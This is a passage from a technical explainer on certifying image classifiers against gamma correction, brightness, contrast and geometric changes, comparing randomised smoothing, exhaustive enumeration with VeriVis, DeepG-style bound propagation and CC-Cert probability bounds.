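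The idealised gamma certificates have the same weakness. The computed values of (x^γ)^β and x^(βγ) usually differ in the last digits, so a base classifier sensitive to that difference could receive a false certificate.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to behave like this. Voráček and Hein are concerned about deliberate fraud, in which a company could use a rigged classifier on pictures close to a known test set and an ordinary network on everything else. They propose a sound version of smoothing for pixel noise that takes almost no extra time on 8-bit images. On the classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the standard ones. Deterministic methods can also issue false certificates because of rounding, although their developers can correct for it.

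### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". A certificate can cover a wrong label, so an attacker who has already changed a picture's label may be able to alter the picture further until the new label is certified. A user therefore can't tell from a certificate whether a picture has been attacked.

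They also warn that certificates can help attackers, who learn which changes are bound to fail and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The first objection is correct, but the conditional guarantee still holds. If a received picture is certified for factors from 0.39 to 1.82 and its label is wrong, then either the classifier also mislabels the original or the attacker used a factor outside 0.55 to 2.56. How useful this is depends on what limits the attacker. The maker of an inspection camera may know how far its gamma setting can drift, while the operator of a website that accepts uploads knows nothing about how people have edited their pictures.

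The second objection is weaker for gamma correction, because an attacker who can query the classifier has only one parameter to vary and can try many values.

Certificates can also serve as evidence before a system goes into use. Voráček and Hein expect regulators to evaluate the certified robustness of safety-critical systems under the European AI Act. A distributional guarantee may be enough for this evaluation, because the regulator has the unaltered test images. With those images, the regulator can also use a much simpler method than smoothing.

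### Checking every version of a picture

After rounding to 8 bits, a picture has only finitely many gamma-corrected versions. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to other edits. Its tool, VeriVis, finds the parameter values at which the stored picture changes, runs the classifier once on each distinct picture, and checks the label. If every label is correct, the classifier is provably robust for that picture over the whole parameter range. The result has no sampling error, and VeriVis doesn't need access to the network's internals.

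They don't treat gamma correction, but the same counting works. Level 128 stays at 128 while γ is between 0.994 and 1.006. As γ rises from 0.71 to 1.33, its stored value falls from 156 to 102, which is 54 changes. A starting level k changes its stored value from m + 1 to m at

γ = log((m + 0.5)/255) / log(k/255)

Sorting these values for all starting levels divides the range into intervals within which the stored picture stays the same. The number of changes is approximately

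255² · (1/(1 + γ_min) − 1/(1 + γ_max))

| Range of γ | Versions at most (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0.86 to 1.15 | 4,700 |
| 0.71 to 1.33 | 10,100 |
| 0.154 to 2.44 | 37,400 |

These limits apply to pictures of any size, because all values at the same level change together. A picture that doesn't use all 256 levels has fewer versions. As a check, the same counting method gives 32,576 versions for contrast factors from 0.5 to 2, which is close to the maximum of 32,512 that Pei and colleagues give.

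At the speed of the rotation experiments by Fischer and colleagues, checking 10,100 versions would take about 1.2 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 8 seconds for an ImageNet picture. The CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures would take under four hours. Exhaustive checking needs about five times as many forward passes as double smoothing, which uses up to 2,000 per picture, but it doesn't need pixel noise, an error allowance or a confidence bound.

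Exhaustive checking would probably also certify far more images than double smoothing. In tests, the augmented network was almost as robust as the smoothed classifier, which certifies 81% of CIFAR-10 images over a much wider range in the idealised setting. If rounding after a mild gamma correction does little harm, exhaustive checking could certify around 80% of stored images for gamma factors from 0.71 to 1.33, compared with 13% to 20% for double smoothing.

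Neither Muravev and Petiushko nor Pei and colleagues ran this experiment, and the estimate could be too high. With steps of 0.01, the robustness tests covered only about 60 of the 10,100 versions in this range, so they may have missed isolated failures.

### What exhaustive checks have found

Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on six ImageNet networks that had no special training against these edits. The table shows how many versions of a picture changed the network's label, averaged over ten pictures.

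| Network | Contrast factor 0.5 to 2 (at most 32,512 versions) | Brightness ±100 levels (at most 200 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5,359 | 39 |
| VGG-19 | 3,496 | 42 |
| MobileNet | 5,208 | 23 |
| Xception | 3,219 | 22 |
| Inception-v3 | 6,725 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 | 8,596 | 43 |

On VGG-19, one of the slowest of these networks, checking one picture took 225 seconds for contrast and 5 seconds for brightness on a 2017 laptop. VeriVis also tested five commercial image-recognition services through their public interfaces. The average number of brightness violations ranged from 25 for Clarifai to 101 for Microsoft.

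Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern to the brightness shifts that changed the label. The violations didn't always lie at the ends of the range, so testing only the strongest changes would not be enough. Coarse steps in γ could also miss violations.

The VeriVis paper doesn't report what share of images passed the contrast and brightness checks. For four other edits, including reflection and median smoothing, MobileNet passed on 28.5% to 34.6% of the 100,000 ImageNet test images, although it labelled 70.7% of the unaltered images correctly. Retraining VGG-16 on the violations that VeriVis found reduced the number of violations by up to 60.2%.

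### When enumeration works

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) rules out enumeration for continuous parameters, and Li and colleagues call it generally infeasible. This objection holds for images kept at full precision. If the attacker has to save the image as an 8-bit file, the rounding that breaks composition also makes enumeration possible.

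Finer rounding makes the list of versions to check longer. If the original has 8 bits per colour channel but the attacker can save the altered image with 16, the range from 0.71 to 1.33 contains about 2.6 million versions, which take five minutes to check for each CIFAR-10 picture.

Exhaustive checking also requires knowing exactly how the attacker's software works. Rounding down instead of to the nearest level produces a different list, as does applying gamma correction in another colour space. A few such variants can be checked separately, but if JPEG compression follows the gamma correction, the check would have to include the compression step at every permitted setting.

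Enumeration starts from the original picture, so it doesn't give individual guarantees. With γ = 1.33, a received picture with 100 black values has 3^100 possible originals from those values alone. Smoothing has an advantage here, at least at full precision, because its certificate for a received picture also covers the original.

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of versions to check. If the attacker saves the picture after each step, gamma correction from 0.71 to 1.33 followed by brightness shifts of up to 100 levels gives about two million versions, which would take four minutes to check per CIFAR-10 picture. Replacing brightness with contrast factors from 0.5 to 2 raises this to 330 million versions and about eleven hours. A separate gamma factor for each colour channel gives around a trillion versions.

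Rotation is harder to enumerate than gamma correction, because pixels at different positions change at different angles. VeriVis keeps the number of rotated versions manageable by moving each pixel to the nearest position on the grid. For rotations of up to 2°, this gives at most 95,496 versions of a 224 by 224 picture. Fischer and colleagues note that the approach becomes infeasible with more elaborate interpolation, such as bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels.

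### Passing a whole range through the network

Other deterministic methods cover a continuous range of parameters without listing every image. They bound each pixel's value over the range, then use those bounds to bound the values in each layer of the network. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no parameter in the range can change the label. The bounds usually loosen with each layer, so these methods work best on small networks.

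Mohapatra and colleagues write the image change itself as extra layers in front of the network. Their layer for contrast and brightness computes

min(max((1 + c) · x + b, 0), 1)

where c changes the contrast and b the brightness. Clipping is part of the formula, so it doesn't invalidate the certificate as it can with smoothing.

The extra layers also encode the fact that one parameter controls all the pixels. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average certified shift in lightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), was only 0.001 when the pixels were treated as independent. It rose to 0.273 with the extra layers and the range split into smaller parts. A grid search found failures at an average shift of 0.303, so the certificates were close to the best possible. However, each certificate rules out a change to only one randomly chosen wrong class, and the CIFAR-10 networks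 labelled only 60% to 70% of unaltered pictures correctly.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, which finds two straight lines for each pixel, one below and one above its value over the parameter range. DeepG first fits the lines to sampled parameters. It then calculates how far the true value could cross each line between samples and moves the lines outwards by that amount. All the paper's contrast and brightness results also include geometric changes.

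| Dataset | Geometric changes | Contrast | Brightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5° | ±5% | ±0.01 | 34.0% |
| MNIST | Shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2% | ±2% | ±0.001 | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Rotation ±10° | ±2% | ±0.01 | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1° | ±1% | ±0.001 | 54.4% |

The percentages count only pictures that the network originally labelled correctly. Since the CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 73.2%, its certified accuracy was about 40%. The ranges are also tiny. A brightness change of 0.001 is a quarter of one level in an 8-bit file, while Li and colleagues certify changes of 0.4.

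For gamma correction, the first stage of DeepG would be easy because it would need no sampling or correction. x^γ is convex in γ, so a straight line between its end points lies above it and any tangent lies below it. For γ from 0.71 to 1.33, the gap between the upper line and a parallel tangent is at most about 0.026, or 6.6 levels. Splitting the range into ten parts reduces the gap to about a tenth of a level.

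The network makes verification difficult. For rotations of up to 2° on CIFAR-10, the verifier that Balunović and colleagues used took an average of 1,652 seconds per picture on an 18-layer network. Exhaustive checking would be about a thousand times faster for stored gamma-corrected pictures, but it would not cover unrounded ones.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, calculate the lines up to 526 times faster than DeepG by replacing its iterative steps with formulas suited to graphics processors. They want to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft, and they reject randomised smoothing because it doesn't give the deterministic guarantees they require. Their method covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, but not gamma correction.

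### Bounding the chance of a failure

*CC-Cert* (2021) offers a weaker guarantee that works for any network and any parametric image change. It bounds the probability that a randomly drawn change alters the label, but some parameters in the range may still alter it.

The method measures Z, the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. If the top class has a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.2, the label can't change while Z is below 0.3, half the gap between them. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), which applies the method to compressed networks, sets out the bound. For a threshold d and any positive t,

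P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td)

The exponential bound can be much tighter than a bound based on the average of Z alone. If Z is always close to 0.05 and d is 0.3, the average gives a bound of about 0.17 on the failure probability. The exponential bound with t = 20 is about 0.007, and a larger t lowers it further.

The expected value on the right has to come from samples, which can miss rare failures. If one draw in 10,000 changes the label, a batch of 1,000 draws will contain no such case about 90% of the time. To reduce this risk, *CC-Cert* calculates the bound on several batches, takes the largest result and increases it by a safety factor.

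A small failure probability is useful against accidental changes, such as a camera setting that drifts at random, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who would search for the one version in 10,000 that fails. For a stored picture and a single gamma factor, checking every version would find the failing one.
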